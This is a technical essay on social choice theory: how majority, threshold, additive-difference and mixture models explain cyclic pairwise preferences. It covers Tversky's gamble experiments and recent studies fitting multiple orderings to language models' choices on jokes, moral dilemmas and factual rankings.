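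Assigning rankings at random shows why this works. For the four-option tournament from the first section, McGarvey's construction gives twelve rankings in which every arc wins by seven to five. If each criterion draws one of these rankings at random, it favours the right option in any given pair with probability 7/12.

Suppose one criterion has nine votes and 100 others have one vote each. On any pair, the wrong option wins about 9% of the time. With six pairs, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most about 56%, so some of the draws must produce the whole tournament. With more options, the majorities in McGarvey's list are narrower and there are more pairs to get right, so there must be more criteria, each with less power.

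The argument depends on the rule turning many votes, each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, into a result that is almost certainly right, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Kalai states in the lecture abstract *Social Choice* that a rule does this exactly when individual Shapley–Shubik power shrinks towards zero.

Kalai and Mossel (2010), in *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory*, call the consequence "complete indeterminacy", meaning that we can't deduce a society's choice on one pair even if we know its choice on every other pair. They also prove that, for rules in which all voters have equivalent roles, any pattern of choices from sets of every size is possible when there are enough voters. Offering an agent three or four options at a time would therefore not solve the observer's problem.

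Kalai's theorem limits what an observer can infer about weights from cycles. If an agent has many criteria and none has much power, the same tournament can come from equal weights or from weights that differ by a factor of ten, with different rankings in each case, and no cycle can distinguish the two. The observer has a better chance when there are few criteria, as with the four that produce the eight-option obstacle.

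Small power is enough for this indeterminacy but not necessary. In the earlier construction with two opposed criteria at 49% each, suppose many small criteria share the remaining 2%. Each heavy criterion has a power of about 1/4, however many small ones there are. But the heavy ones cancel each other out, so the small ones can still produce any tournament.

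## The same cycle from two criteria under other combination rules

Under majority rule, a three-option cycle proves that an agent has at least three criteria, whatever their weights. Some other combination rules can produce the same cycle from two criteria, so all the counts in the previous sections depend on the assumption that the agent decides by majority.

### A threshold on the first criterion

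Tversky described one such rule in 1969. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than three points, the employer picks the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced applicant. Tversky called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. "Lexicographic" means that the criteria apply in a fixed order, as when we alphabetise words letter by letter, and a semiorder is an ordering in which small differences don't count.

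Take three options with these scores:

| Option | First criterion | Second criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0 | 2 |
| y | 1 | 1 |
| z | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent chooses between two options by the first criterion if their scores on it differ by at least 2, and by the second criterion otherwise. Options x and y differ by only 1 on the first criterion, so the agent uses the second and chooses x. It chooses y over z for the same reason. But x and z differ by 2 on the first criterion, so the agent uses that criterion and chooses z. The result is the cycle x → y → z → x.

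The two criteria rank the options in opposite orders, so a majority vote between them would tie on every pair. The threshold rule produces a cycle because it uses the size of the differences on the first criterion. That criterion must therefore give each option a score, not just a rank.

The threshold determines whether the choices form a cycle, as the weights do under majority rule. In this example, any threshold above 1 and up to 2 produces the cycle. The first criterion decides every pair if the threshold is lower, and the second decides every pair if it is higher, so the choices form a ranking in both cases.

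### What two criteria and a threshold can produce

The example extends to any number of options. Suppose eleven options are numbered 1 to 11, and each option's number is its score on the first criterion. The second criterion ranks them in the opposite order, with option 1 at the top. If the threshold is 6, option 1 beats options 2 to 6 and loses to options 7 to 11. Option 9 beats 10 and 11, whose scores are close to its own, and 1, 2 and 3, whose scores are at least 6 lower. Every option beats the next five around a circle, counting from 11 back to 1. This is the circular tournament from the section on eleven options, where producing it by majority rule takes three criteria.

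The two counts can differ only so much, because majority rule needs at most five votes to reproduce anything that two criteria and a threshold can produce. Two of the votes copy the second criterion's ranking. The other three all follow the first criterion on every pair it decides, and split two to one on every other pair. If the first criterion decides a pair, those three votes are a majority. If it doesn't, the two copies and at least one of the other three form a majority for the second criterion's choice.

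To construct the three rankings, divide the options into bands by their first score, each band as wide as the threshold. The first criterion never decides between options in the same band, and always decides between options that are two or more bands apart. The rankings are as follows:

- The first lists the bands from highest to lowest, but reverses the order of the scores within each band.
- The second joins the top band to the next one, the third to the fourth, and so on. Within each joined pair, it adds the threshold to the scores in the lower band and then sorts the options by score, with ties going to the upper band.
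- The third does the same but leaves the top band alone and joins the second band to the third, the fourth to the fifth, and so on.

Adding the threshold moves an option above exactly the options in the next band up that are too close to it for the first criterion to decide. The last two rankings therefore disagree about every such pair, and the first ranking disagrees with both about pairs within a band.

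An observer who assumes majority rule could therefore mistake an agent with two criteria for one with three, or perhaps five, but never for one with seven. Neither five equal criteria nor two criteria with a threshold can produce the 23-option Paley tournament.

This rule also can't produce most large tournaments. With 20 options, it takes about 122 bits to specify two rankings, and at most another 40 to specify how far down the first ranking each option's large differences begin. Specifying a tournament takes 190 bits, so the rule can produce fewer than one in 200 million of them. If an agent's choices among 20 options did fit the rule, chance would be a very poor explanation.

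### Weighing one difference against another

With a threshold, a large enough difference on the first criterion makes the second irrelevant. Tversky also proposed a rule that always uses both, the *additive difference model*. For each criterion, the agent takes the difference between the two options' scores, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. It chooses x over y if

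φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … > 0

where x₁ is the score of x on the first criterion, and each φ is the function that converts differences on one criterion. Tversky assumes that these functions are continuous and increasing, and that reversing a difference reverses the sign of the result.

This rule can produce the earlier cycle without a threshold. Suppose φ₁ squares the difference and keeps its sign, while φ₂ multiplies the difference by 1.5. Comparing x with y gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so x wins, and y beats z by the same amount. But comparing x with z gives −4 + 3 = −1, so z wins, because squaring makes the first criterion outweigh the second when the differences are larger.

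Tversky proved exactly when the additive difference model rules out cycles, counting only criteria on which the options differ:

- With one criterion, it always does.
- With two criteria, it does only if the functions are the same apart from a change of units, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t.
- With three or more criteria, it does only if every function is a straight line through zero, φ(d) = td, where t may differ between criteria.

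In the last case, the agent in effect gives each option a weighted total score and chooses the option with the higher score. So if an agent has at least three criteria and at least one function is curved, some of the possible options form a cycle, though an experimenter may not know which ones.

Majority rule and the threshold rule are extreme versions of the same model, with functions that jump. Under majority rule, any positive difference, however small, counts for the criterion's full weight. Under the threshold rule, a small difference on the first criterion counts for nothing, and a large one outweighs any difference on the second.

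### Tversky's experiment with gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to produce cycles in people who use a threshold. Each offers a chance of winning a prize and otherwise pays nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

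The participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and eight of them showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, those eight each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Other gambles appeared in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session, the participant played one of the chosen gambles for real money.

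The next table gives the share of trials in which participant 1 chose the gamble on the left over the one at the top.

| | b | c | d | e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

This participant usually chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but chose e over a 85% of the time. If we count the more frequent choice in each pair as the preference, each gamble beats the next two around a circle. Majority rule needs at least three criteria to produce this pattern. Two criteria, the prize and the chance of winning it, are enough if the person takes the larger prize when the chances differ by less than 3/24 and the better chance otherwise.

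Six of the eight participants had at least one cycle in their more frequent choices, and the violations were statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. In an interview afterwards, another participant described using much the same rule, taking the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked, the participant didn't think this could lead to cycles but wasn't sure.

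Tversky got similar results with college applicants described by three scores. After a preliminary test of 36 students, 15 went on to the main part. About 31% of their triples were cyclic. The expected rate was 20% from inconsistent answers alone and 30% under the threshold rule.

### Whether the data show real cycles

In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test, and only one of the five significant results remained significant after they corrected it.

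*Transitivity of preferences* also tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality, which requires the choice frequencies around a three-option cycle to add up to between 1 and 2. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it, but only participant 3 did so by a statistically significant amount. That person chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time, for a total of 2.35. Participant 1 exceeded the limit in several triples, but never by more than 0.15, which could easily be chance.

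The same researchers repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Across 54 tests, they found two significant violations, both by the same person. Testing at the 5% level would give two or three by chance.

Passing the triangle inequality doesn't prove that a person's preferences are consistent, though. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives the example of someone whose choices form a cycle every time, 66 times in one direction and 34 in the other. Each choice in the more common cycle has a frequency of 0.66, so the total is 1.98 and the person passes. Birnbaum argues that researchers should look at which choices occur together within each round. Nobody can do this for Tversky's participants, because the surviving data contain only the overall frequencies.

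Birnbaum also doubted that a person's repeated answers are independent of each other, as the statistical test requires. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the assumption in *Reply* and reported that the replication data passed an established test of independence.

More recent analyses give Tversky more support. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2014 analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober that compared how well different hypotheses predicted the choices. It found strong evidence of cycles in the more frequent choices of six of the eight participants. It also found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for three of the eight.

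Ranyard and colleagues then fitted a threshold model with random variation and a version of the additive difference model to Tversky's data and four replications. Both models allow cycles. The additive difference model did significantly better for about 20% of all participants. Some of these people therefore probably have circular preferences, but the evidence that they use a threshold is weaker. We can't tell from Tversky's eight participants how common such cycles are, because he selected them for signs of this behaviour.

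### Unanimity leaves pairs undecided

At the opposite extreme, an agent might choose one option over another only if all its criteria agree. Such an agent can never have a cycle, because if all its criteria rank A above B and B above C, they all rank A above C too. The agent leaves undecided any pair on which its criteria disagree.

The record's *order dimension*, which Dushnik and Miller introduced in 1941, is the smallest number of rankings that agree on exactly the decided pairs. If A and B each beat C but the agent can't decide between A and B, the order dimension is 2, and the rankings A > B > C and B > A > C produce the record. Bachmeier and colleagues point out that unanimity and majority rule are the same when there are only two criteria.

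Six options can require three criteria. Call them A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3, and suppose that each A beats the two Bs with a different number. All other pairs are undecided. These rankings produce the record:

- A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3
- A3, A1, B2, A2, B3, B1
- A1, A2, B3, A3, B1, B2

Two criteria are too few. Since A1 and B1 are undecided, some criterion must rank B1 above A1, or the vote for A1 would be unanimous. Likewise, some criterion must rank B2 above A2, and some criterion must rank B3 above A3. No single criterion can reverse two of these pairs. If one ranked B1 above A1 and B2 above A2, it would also have to rank A1 above B2 and A2 above B1, because each A beats the other Bs unanimously, and these four rankings form a circle.

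The same argument works for longer lists, so an observer can prove with 102 options that an agent has at least 51 criteria. Under majority rule, the observer might need about 800.

An agent forced to choose needs a way to settle the undecided pairs. If it has two criteria and settles their disagreements with a third ranking, it follows majority rule among three criteria, and cycles become possible again.

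### Choosing from larger sets

Economists have also counted internal rankings for agents that choose from sets of every size. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002), the agent applies one ranking at a time, and which one it applies can depend on the options available. For example, a diner picks chicken when the only other dish is steak, but picks steak when the menu also includes frog's legs, perhaps because frog's legs suggest a good kitchen.

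The model assumes that an observer knows which single option the agent picks from every possible set of the N options. A collection of rankings without ties, which Kalai and colleagues call rationales, explains the choices if, for each set, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above the others in that set.

They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough. Let b be an option that the agent does not choose when all N are available. Each other option has a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the agent chooses an option other than b from some set, that option's ranking explains the choice. If the agent chooses b, at least one option must be missing from the set, and the missing option's ranking puts b first among those that remain.

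They also prove that, as N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain falls to zero. When N is large, an agent that chose at random from each set would therefore almost certainly appear to have the maximum number of rationales.

These large counts depend on seeing choices from sets of more than two options. If an observer sees only pairs, any ranking and its reverse can explain every choice, as the first section showed. For a three-option cycle, two rankings are enough even if we include the choice from all three options, since N − 1 = 2.

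The explanation with the fewest rationales can also be far from the way the agent actually chooses. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs only one ranking and a simple habit. If each choice must instead be the top item in some ranking, explaining the choices among N slices takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, or ten for 1,000 slices. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale, from sets with an odd number of candidates, takes more than 9,400 rankings when there are 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a balance between two opposite rankings may be a better explanation.

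### How many selves explain an inconsistency

In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) model each choice as the joint result of several internal selves. Each self has a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, and the rule for combining these numbers can depend on which options are available.

They measure inconsistency by counting violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives. This principle requires that an agent that chooses an option from a set also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Suppose an agent with the cycle A → B → C → A picks A when all three are available. It violates the principle once, because it picks C when only A and C are available.

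An early version of the work, *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), showed that the number of selves needed grows at most in proportion to the number of violations, for every combination rule in a class that satisfies some simple conditions. With any of these rules, a finite number of selves can therefore explain any choices. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012) showed that if the rule is also scale-invariant, at most five "reasons" are needed for every "mistake", apart from special cases.

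Majority rule has a similar limit, which grows with the number of arcs that a single ranking doesn't match. Both results give a sufficient number of criteria, so an observer can't use either one to infer that an agent with many inconsistencies has many selves.

Ambrus and Rozen conclude that unless researchers limit the number of selves, they usually cannot make testable predictions, even if they know exactly how the selves combine. McGarvey's theorem implies the same for majority rule.

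### Evidence about the combination rule

Some theories derive cycles from a single evaluator. In regret theory, for example, one function compares the two gambles' prizes directly. The table therefore ranges from rules that need only one criterion to produce a cycle to rules that cannot produce one with any number of criteria.

| Combination rule | Fewest criteria for a three-option cycle |
| --- | --- |
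| One evaluator compares the two options directly | 1 |
| The first criterion decides large differences, the second decides the rest | 2 |
| Converted differences are added, with suitably different functions | 2 |
| The situation selects which ranking decides | 2 |
| Simple majority, with equal or unequal weights | 3 |
| More than two-thirds of the weight must agree | No number is enough |
| All criteria must agree | No number is enough |
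| Each option gets a fixed total score | No number is enough |

An observer could test for majority rule by changing the sizes of the differences between options without changing how any criterion ranks them, which would leave majority choices the same. Tversky tried this with 36 other students and three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 students showed the pattern he was looking for. Six did when he doubled the differences in probability and kept the prizes the same, and eight did when he kept the original probabilities but made the differences between prizes smaller. This counts against any rule that uses only the rankings, although larger differences might also have reduced the number of mistakes.

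An observer can distinguish a threshold rule from the additive difference model by making the difference on the first criterion large and then continuing to improve the losing option on the second. A big enough improvement might change the choice under the additive difference model, but no improvement can under a threshold rule. Birnbaum (2010) used three new tests of threshold rules for choices between gambles and found that few people's choices fitted any such rule.

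Letting the agent decline to choose is a simple test for unanimity. An agent that requires unanimity should decline whenever its criteria disagree, while one that follows simple majority with an odd number of equal criteria should never need to.

It also helps to know how the options differ. Tversky's gambles differ only in the prize and the chance of winning, so a majority vote between those two attributes could not produce a cycle. Adding the obvious third criterion, average payout, would not produce one either, because it ranks the gambles in the same order as the chance of winning, and the majority would always follow that order. Majority rule could explain participant 1's cycles only with a less obvious criterion, such as one that ranks a middle gamble first.

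## Repeated choices by language models

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because software draws its words at random from probabilities the model computes. An observer can therefore repeat a comparison many times and record a *choice frequency*, the share of trials in which the model chooses one option over the other.

How much this adds to a record of only the winners depends on how the agent's criteria produce a choice. All the criteria may vote on every choice, as in most of the earlier examples. Or one criterion may decide each choice alone, selected at random with a probability equal to its weight.

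### Voting and taking turns

Take the first section's three rankings, and give them unequal weights:

- Criterion 1, with 40% of the weight: A, B, C, D
- Criterion 2, with 35%: B, C, D, A
- Criterion 3, with 25%: D, A, B, C

| Choice | Criteria that agree | Frequency under voting | Frequency under turn-taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 1 and 3 | 100% | 65% |
| A over C | 1 and 3 | 100% | 65% |
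| D over A | 2 and 3 | 100% | 60% |
| B over C | all | 100% | 100% |
| B over D | 1 and 2 | 100% | 75% |
| C over D | 1 and 2 | 100% | 75% |

If the criteria vote without mistakes, the result is the same every time, so repeating the question adds no information. If instead a single criterion decides each trial, and each does so in proportion to its weight, the agent chooses A over B with a frequency equal to the total weight of the criteria that rank A higher. An observer who knew the three rankings could then calculate the weights from these frequencies. For example, only criterion 3 ranks D above B, so its weight is 25%, the share of trials in which the agent chooses D over B.

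The more frequent choice in each pair is the same whether the criteria vote or take turns deciding. An observer who records only that choice can't tell the two apart, and McGarvey's theorem applies to both.

Voting can also produce intermediate frequencies if the criteria make mistakes. Suppose each of three equal criteria independently votes for the wrong option 10% of the time. The agent then chooses the option most of them favor 97% of the time when all three agree and 83% when they split two to one. An observer could infer the margins from these frequencies if they knew that mistakes were equally common on every pair.

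### A test for turn-taking

The triangle inequality from the earlier sections tests for turn-taking among fixed rankings, under which the three frequencies around any cycle add up to at most 2. The voters who make mistakes 10% of the time can exceed this limit. With Condorcet's rankings, their majority chooses A over B, B over C and C over A about 83% of the time each, for a total of about 2.48.

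*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) gives a simpler violation, in which an agent always chooses x over y and y over z, but chooses x over z only half the time. Every criterion the agent ever uses must rank x above y and y above z, so the agent should always choose x over z. The frequencies of x over y, y over z and z over x add up to 2.5, which exceeds the limit of 2.

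Mathematicians extend the test to more options by treating each complete set of frequencies as a point with one coordinate per pair. The points that turn-taking can produce form a solid called the *linear ordering polytope*, whose corners are the individual rankings. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) describes these points as exactly the weighted averages of the corners. Wasson and colleagues note that with five or fewer options, a set of frequencies belongs to the polytope if every triple passes the sum-to-2 test in both directions.

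Six options can pass on every triple and still fail. Use the names A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3 from the six-option example in the previous section, and suppose that the agent chooses as follows:

- It always chooses an A over a B with a different number.
- It chooses equally often between an A and the B with the same number.
- It chooses equally often between any two As and between any two Bs.

No triple's frequencies add up to more than 2. But every criterion must rank each A above the two Bs with different numbers, and the earlier example showed that such a ranking can put at most one B above the A with the same number. So the frequencies of B1 over A1, B2 over A2 and B3 over A3 can add up to at most 1, but this agent's add up to 1.5.

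In principle, a computer can test choices among any number of options by searching for weights on the possible rankings that reproduce the frequencies. This is easy for seven options, which have 5,040 rankings, but ten options have about 3.6 million. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) mentions doubts that anyone could find a manageable list of conditions that works for every number of options, because a closely related problem is NP-hard.

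The test also needs many trials. If an agent chooses with probability 2/3 along each of a cycle's three arcs, the true total is exactly 2, but 100 trials per pair will give a total of 2.1 or more about 12% of the time.

### Decisive choices in large tournaments

Alon (2002), in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations*, proved that for almost every large tournament, any turn-taking agent whose more frequent choices match the tournament must be almost evenly split on at least one pair of options. The agent picks its more frequent choice from that pair with a frequency of at most one half plus a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of options.

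To prove this, suppose the agent chose the winner of every pair at least 60% of the time. A criterion drawn at random according to the weights would agree with at least 60% of the arcs on average, so at least one criterion would agree with at least 60% of them. But when coin tosses decide the direction of each arc, no ranking is likely to agree with much more than half of the arcs. With 1,000 options, there is almost no chance that any ranking agrees with even 58%.

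If an agent's choices formed such a tournament and it chose every winner 90% of the time, it could not be switching between criteria and using one for each choice. Showing this rarely requires Alon's theorem, because under such switching the three frequencies in a single three-option cycle cannot all exceed 2/3. The theorem adds most when there are hundreds or thousands of options. For the 23-option Paley tournament, whose best ranking matches 161 of 253 arcs, the same averaging argument lowers the limit only to about 64%.

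Alon also proved that for every tournament on n options, some set of weighted rankings supports every arc with a frequency of at least 1/2 + 1/(16√n). For 1,000 options, this guarantees a frequency of only 50.2%.

If a turn-taking agent chooses decisively, a small number of votes can reproduce its winners. Suppose it chooses the winner of every pair at least 60% of the time. By Alon's argument, some random sample of about 100 ln n of the agent's criteria, where n is the number of options, gives the same winners by majority vote. For a million options, that is about 1,400 votes, whereas the hardest tournaments of that size need more than 25,000.

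### Exact frequencies do not identify the criteria

Suppose an agent has two criteria, which rank four options a, b, c, d and d, c, b, a, and each criterion is equally likely to decide each choice. The criteria disagree about every pair, so the agent chooses each option half the time in all six pairs. A second agent, whose criteria rank the options a, c, b, d and d, b, c, a, has the same choice frequencies. The two agents have no ranking in common, but no number of pairwise trials can distinguish them from each other or from an agent that tosses a coin.

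An observer has far fewer frequencies than weights to work out. With four options, there are six frequencies and 24 rankings, each with its own weight. With seven, there are 21 frequencies and 5,040 rankings.

The frequencies set a minimum for the number of criteria. Two criteria with weights of 30% and 70%, for example, can produce only the frequencies 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%. The frequencies of 60%, 65% and 75% in the earlier table therefore require at least three criteria. An observer can never prove that an agent has more than n(n − 1)/2 + 1 criteria, because some collection of at most that many rankings can reproduce any frequencies that turn-taking produces. For seven options the limit is 22, though the agent may have more.

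This way of counting fails if the model sometimes misapplies its criteria, because a slightly different error rate on each pair would make every frequency different.

### What would identify them

An observer learns more from several choices if the agent uses the same criterion for all of them. Whenever the agent chooses a over b, it also chooses b over c in the first example above, but c over b in the second. An observer can therefore tell the two agents apart by asking two questions in the same episode.

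Asking several questions in one episode can also distinguish turn-taking from voting. Suppose that three criteria with Condorcet's rankings vote, and each makes independent mistakes 25% of the time. The agent then follows each arc of the cycle about 66% of the time, which turn-taking could also produce. But if the observer asks about all three pairs in one episode, the voting agent completes a cycle about 32% of the time, while an agent that keeps one criterion for the whole episode never does. This test is harder to apply to a language model because later answers may depend on earlier ones in the same conversation.

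Offering more than two options at a time also helps tell the agents apart. From a, b and c, the first agent chooses only a or c, while the second chooses only a or b. But even knowing how often an agent chooses each option from every possible set may not be enough to identify its rankings. An agent that uses the rankings a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c equally often makes the same choices, with the same frequencies, as one that uses a > b > d > c and b > a > c > d equally often. If the agent gives a full ranking each time, the ambiguity disappears, because each answer shows one criterion's whole ranking.

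The remaining approach is to assume a particular mathematical form for the criteria. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, each option i has a positive score c_i, and the agent chooses i over j with probability

c_i / (c_i + c_j)

In a Bradley–Terry model, an option with twice the score of another wins two-thirds of the time. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is a turn-taking agent in which each criterion is a list of scores rather than a strict ranking.

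Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise frequencies almost always determine a mixture of two such lists if there are at least five options. Four options are too few because they provide only six frequencies for seven unknowns: one weight and six scores, after fixing one score in each list to set its scale. Five options provide ten frequencies for nine unknowns.

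"Almost always" is necessary. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions so rare that a randomly chosen mixture has zero probability of being one. An equally weighted mixture of two lists with exactly opposite preferences is an exception, because it gives a probability of one half for every pair, whatever the scores are.

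Richer data can remove the exceptions. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings by drawing options one at a time, each with a probability proportional to its score among those that remain. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that comparisons of pairs can never strictly identify a mixture of two or more of these models. They also showed that any one of the following is enough for two:

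- rankings of the top three options
- rankings of the top two, together with comparisons of pairs
- first choices from sets of two, three and four options
- rankings of sets of four options

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that even full rankings can't strictly identify k components if there are 2k − 1 or fewer options. They warned about an earlier analysis of an Irish election with five candidates, which fitted four components and interpreted them as blocs of voters. Four components need at least eight options, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well. The problem becomes less serious with more options, and full rankings of ten options can generically identify up to 24 components.

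### Fitting several orderings to seven language models

Chawla and colleagues applied a mixture of this kind to seven open-weight language models in September 2026. They gave each model four tasks, each with 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. In two tasks, the models judged which of two jokes is funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two tasks had factual answers, and the models chose the American city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life.

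They asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, and repeated each of these eight versions several times, though they do not give the exact number. They labelled the two items with randomly chosen letters so that a bias towards the letter A, for example, would not favour any particular item.

The researchers first tested whether one score per item, plus random noise, could explain the choices. If it could, the choice frequencies would satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if a model chooses X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time each, it chooses X over Z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. They found the best-fitting curve relating choice frequencies to differences between the items' average success rates, then simulated choices from it 1,000 times. The models' real choices violated the condition by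 more than the simulated ones did. This was also true when they analysed each of the eight versions of the question separately.

The violations varied widely in size. The typical excess over the simulations was 0.02 percentage points per triple for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and more than 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

The test rejects a single score with the same noise on every item, but it doesn't rule out a single ranking. In Birnbaum's earlier example, a person with a fixed ranking also violates the condition because they make more mistakes on one pair than on the others. The test also doesn't check the sum-to-2 limit, so it doesn't show whether turn-taking could produce the choices.

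The researchers then fitted a mixture with up to five lists of scores. For each choice, the mixture draws list k with probability π_k. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule. The coin represents cases in which a language model says that it is picking at random. The probability of choosing i over j is therefore

the sum over k of π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × c_ik / (c_ik + c_jk)]

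where c_ik is item i's score on list k.

The study used a statistical assumption called a Dirichlet process prior instead of choosing the number of lists directly. This prior favours concentrating the weight on a few lists unless the data support more. The effective number of lists, calculated from the weights, is 1 if one list has all the weight and 2 if two lists share it equally. For human answers to the car dilemmas, the study found weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of 2.57.

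| Language model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

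(Asterisks mark fits in which the calculation did not settle reliably.)

The highest effective numbers are close to the cap of five, so a higher cap might have raised them. Eight of the 28 fits put practically all the weight on one ordering, although the first test had rejected a single score in those cases too. For example, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had some of the largest violations, at nearly 8 percentage points, but its effective number is 1.00, so the fit does not explain those violations by several orderings.

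### How well the mixture predicts

Extra orderings always make it easier to match the data used in fitting, so a stronger reason to prefer several orderings to one would be better predictions of data left out of the fitting. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups. They fitted the mixture to four groups and predicted the frequencies in the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. The mixture predicted as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases, whether or not the single ordering included the coin toss.

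The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas. For jokes and city populations they were small or absent, even though several models had effective numbers of 2 or more on those tasks. The researchers show the sizes of the gains only in a chart. They compared the mixture only with single lists, not with other rules that can produce cycles, such as one that compares items on two dimensions. The gains are therefore evidence against a single list of scores, but not for turn-taking over other ways of combining criteria.

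The researchers also planted known orderings in artificial data and checked whether the method recovered them. With one planted ordering, the correlation between the true and estimated scores was 1.00. With five, it was 0.95 in the reported example, and most of the error came from the orderings with the least weight. Recovery was poor when most choices were coin tosses or when there were many similar orderings. The method can usually find planted orderings when the data come from the kind of mixture it assumes, as all the artificial data did. The test therefore doesn't show how many orderings it would find for an agent whose criteria vote or use a threshold.

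Some of the fitted orderings are easy to interpret. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ordering, which ranked children and pregnant women high and executives and criminals low. The ordering with 59% of the weight in the human answers was similar, with a correlation of 0.68. Another human ordering, with 26% of the weight, ranked doctors and executives high instead. Gemma 3 12B had two main orderings that matched neither pattern, and its overall ranking had almost no correlation with that of its successor.

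On the factual tasks, the orderings seem to reflect confusion instead of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two orderings (with 29% and 12% of the weight) and 41st in the ordering with the most weight. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. A single belief about a city's size that varies from trial to trial could produce this pattern, even if the model had no separate evaluators that each ranked all 50 cities.

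The researchers acknowledge that their method can't separate several orderings from random errors correlated across items. They have no independent evidence for the orderings, such as a pattern in the model's written reasoning. They also fitted the mixture to totals from all eight versions of each question. If one wording led a model to follow one ordering and another wording led it to a second, the totals would look like turn-taking, even though the wording determined the ordering.

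### A direct test with moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested turn-taking directly in November 2026 and kept each version of their questions separate. Five language models judged which of two short descriptions of wrongdoing was worse. Each description violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. There were six sets of descriptions, ranging from most to least severe, and each was presented in two orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all.

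The researchers asked the language model to reply "1" or "2" and recorded the probability it assigned to each as the first thing it would write. They used these probabilities as exact choice frequencies, so they didn't need to repeat any question.

| Language model | Fits one ordering | Fits one ordering at 90% or more | Fits turn-taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
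| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

To fit a single ranking, a model had to choose the higher-ranked violation at least half the time on every pair. To fit turn-taking among rankings, some set of weights on the 5,040 possible rankings had to reproduce all 21 probabilities. A computer search found no such weights for 47 of the 60 sets, including every set from Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

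At least 23 sets fitted one ordering but not turn-taking, even though one ordering is the simplest case of turn-taking. This can happen because the one-ordering test tolerates any error rate below one half. Suppose a model chooses x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% of the time and x over z 97% of the time. It plainly ranks them x, y, z, but it fails the turn-taking test because the frequencies around the cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) add up to 2.01, and turn-taking allows at most 2. The researchers do not say how large a discrepancy they allowed, so some of the failures could be as slight as this one.

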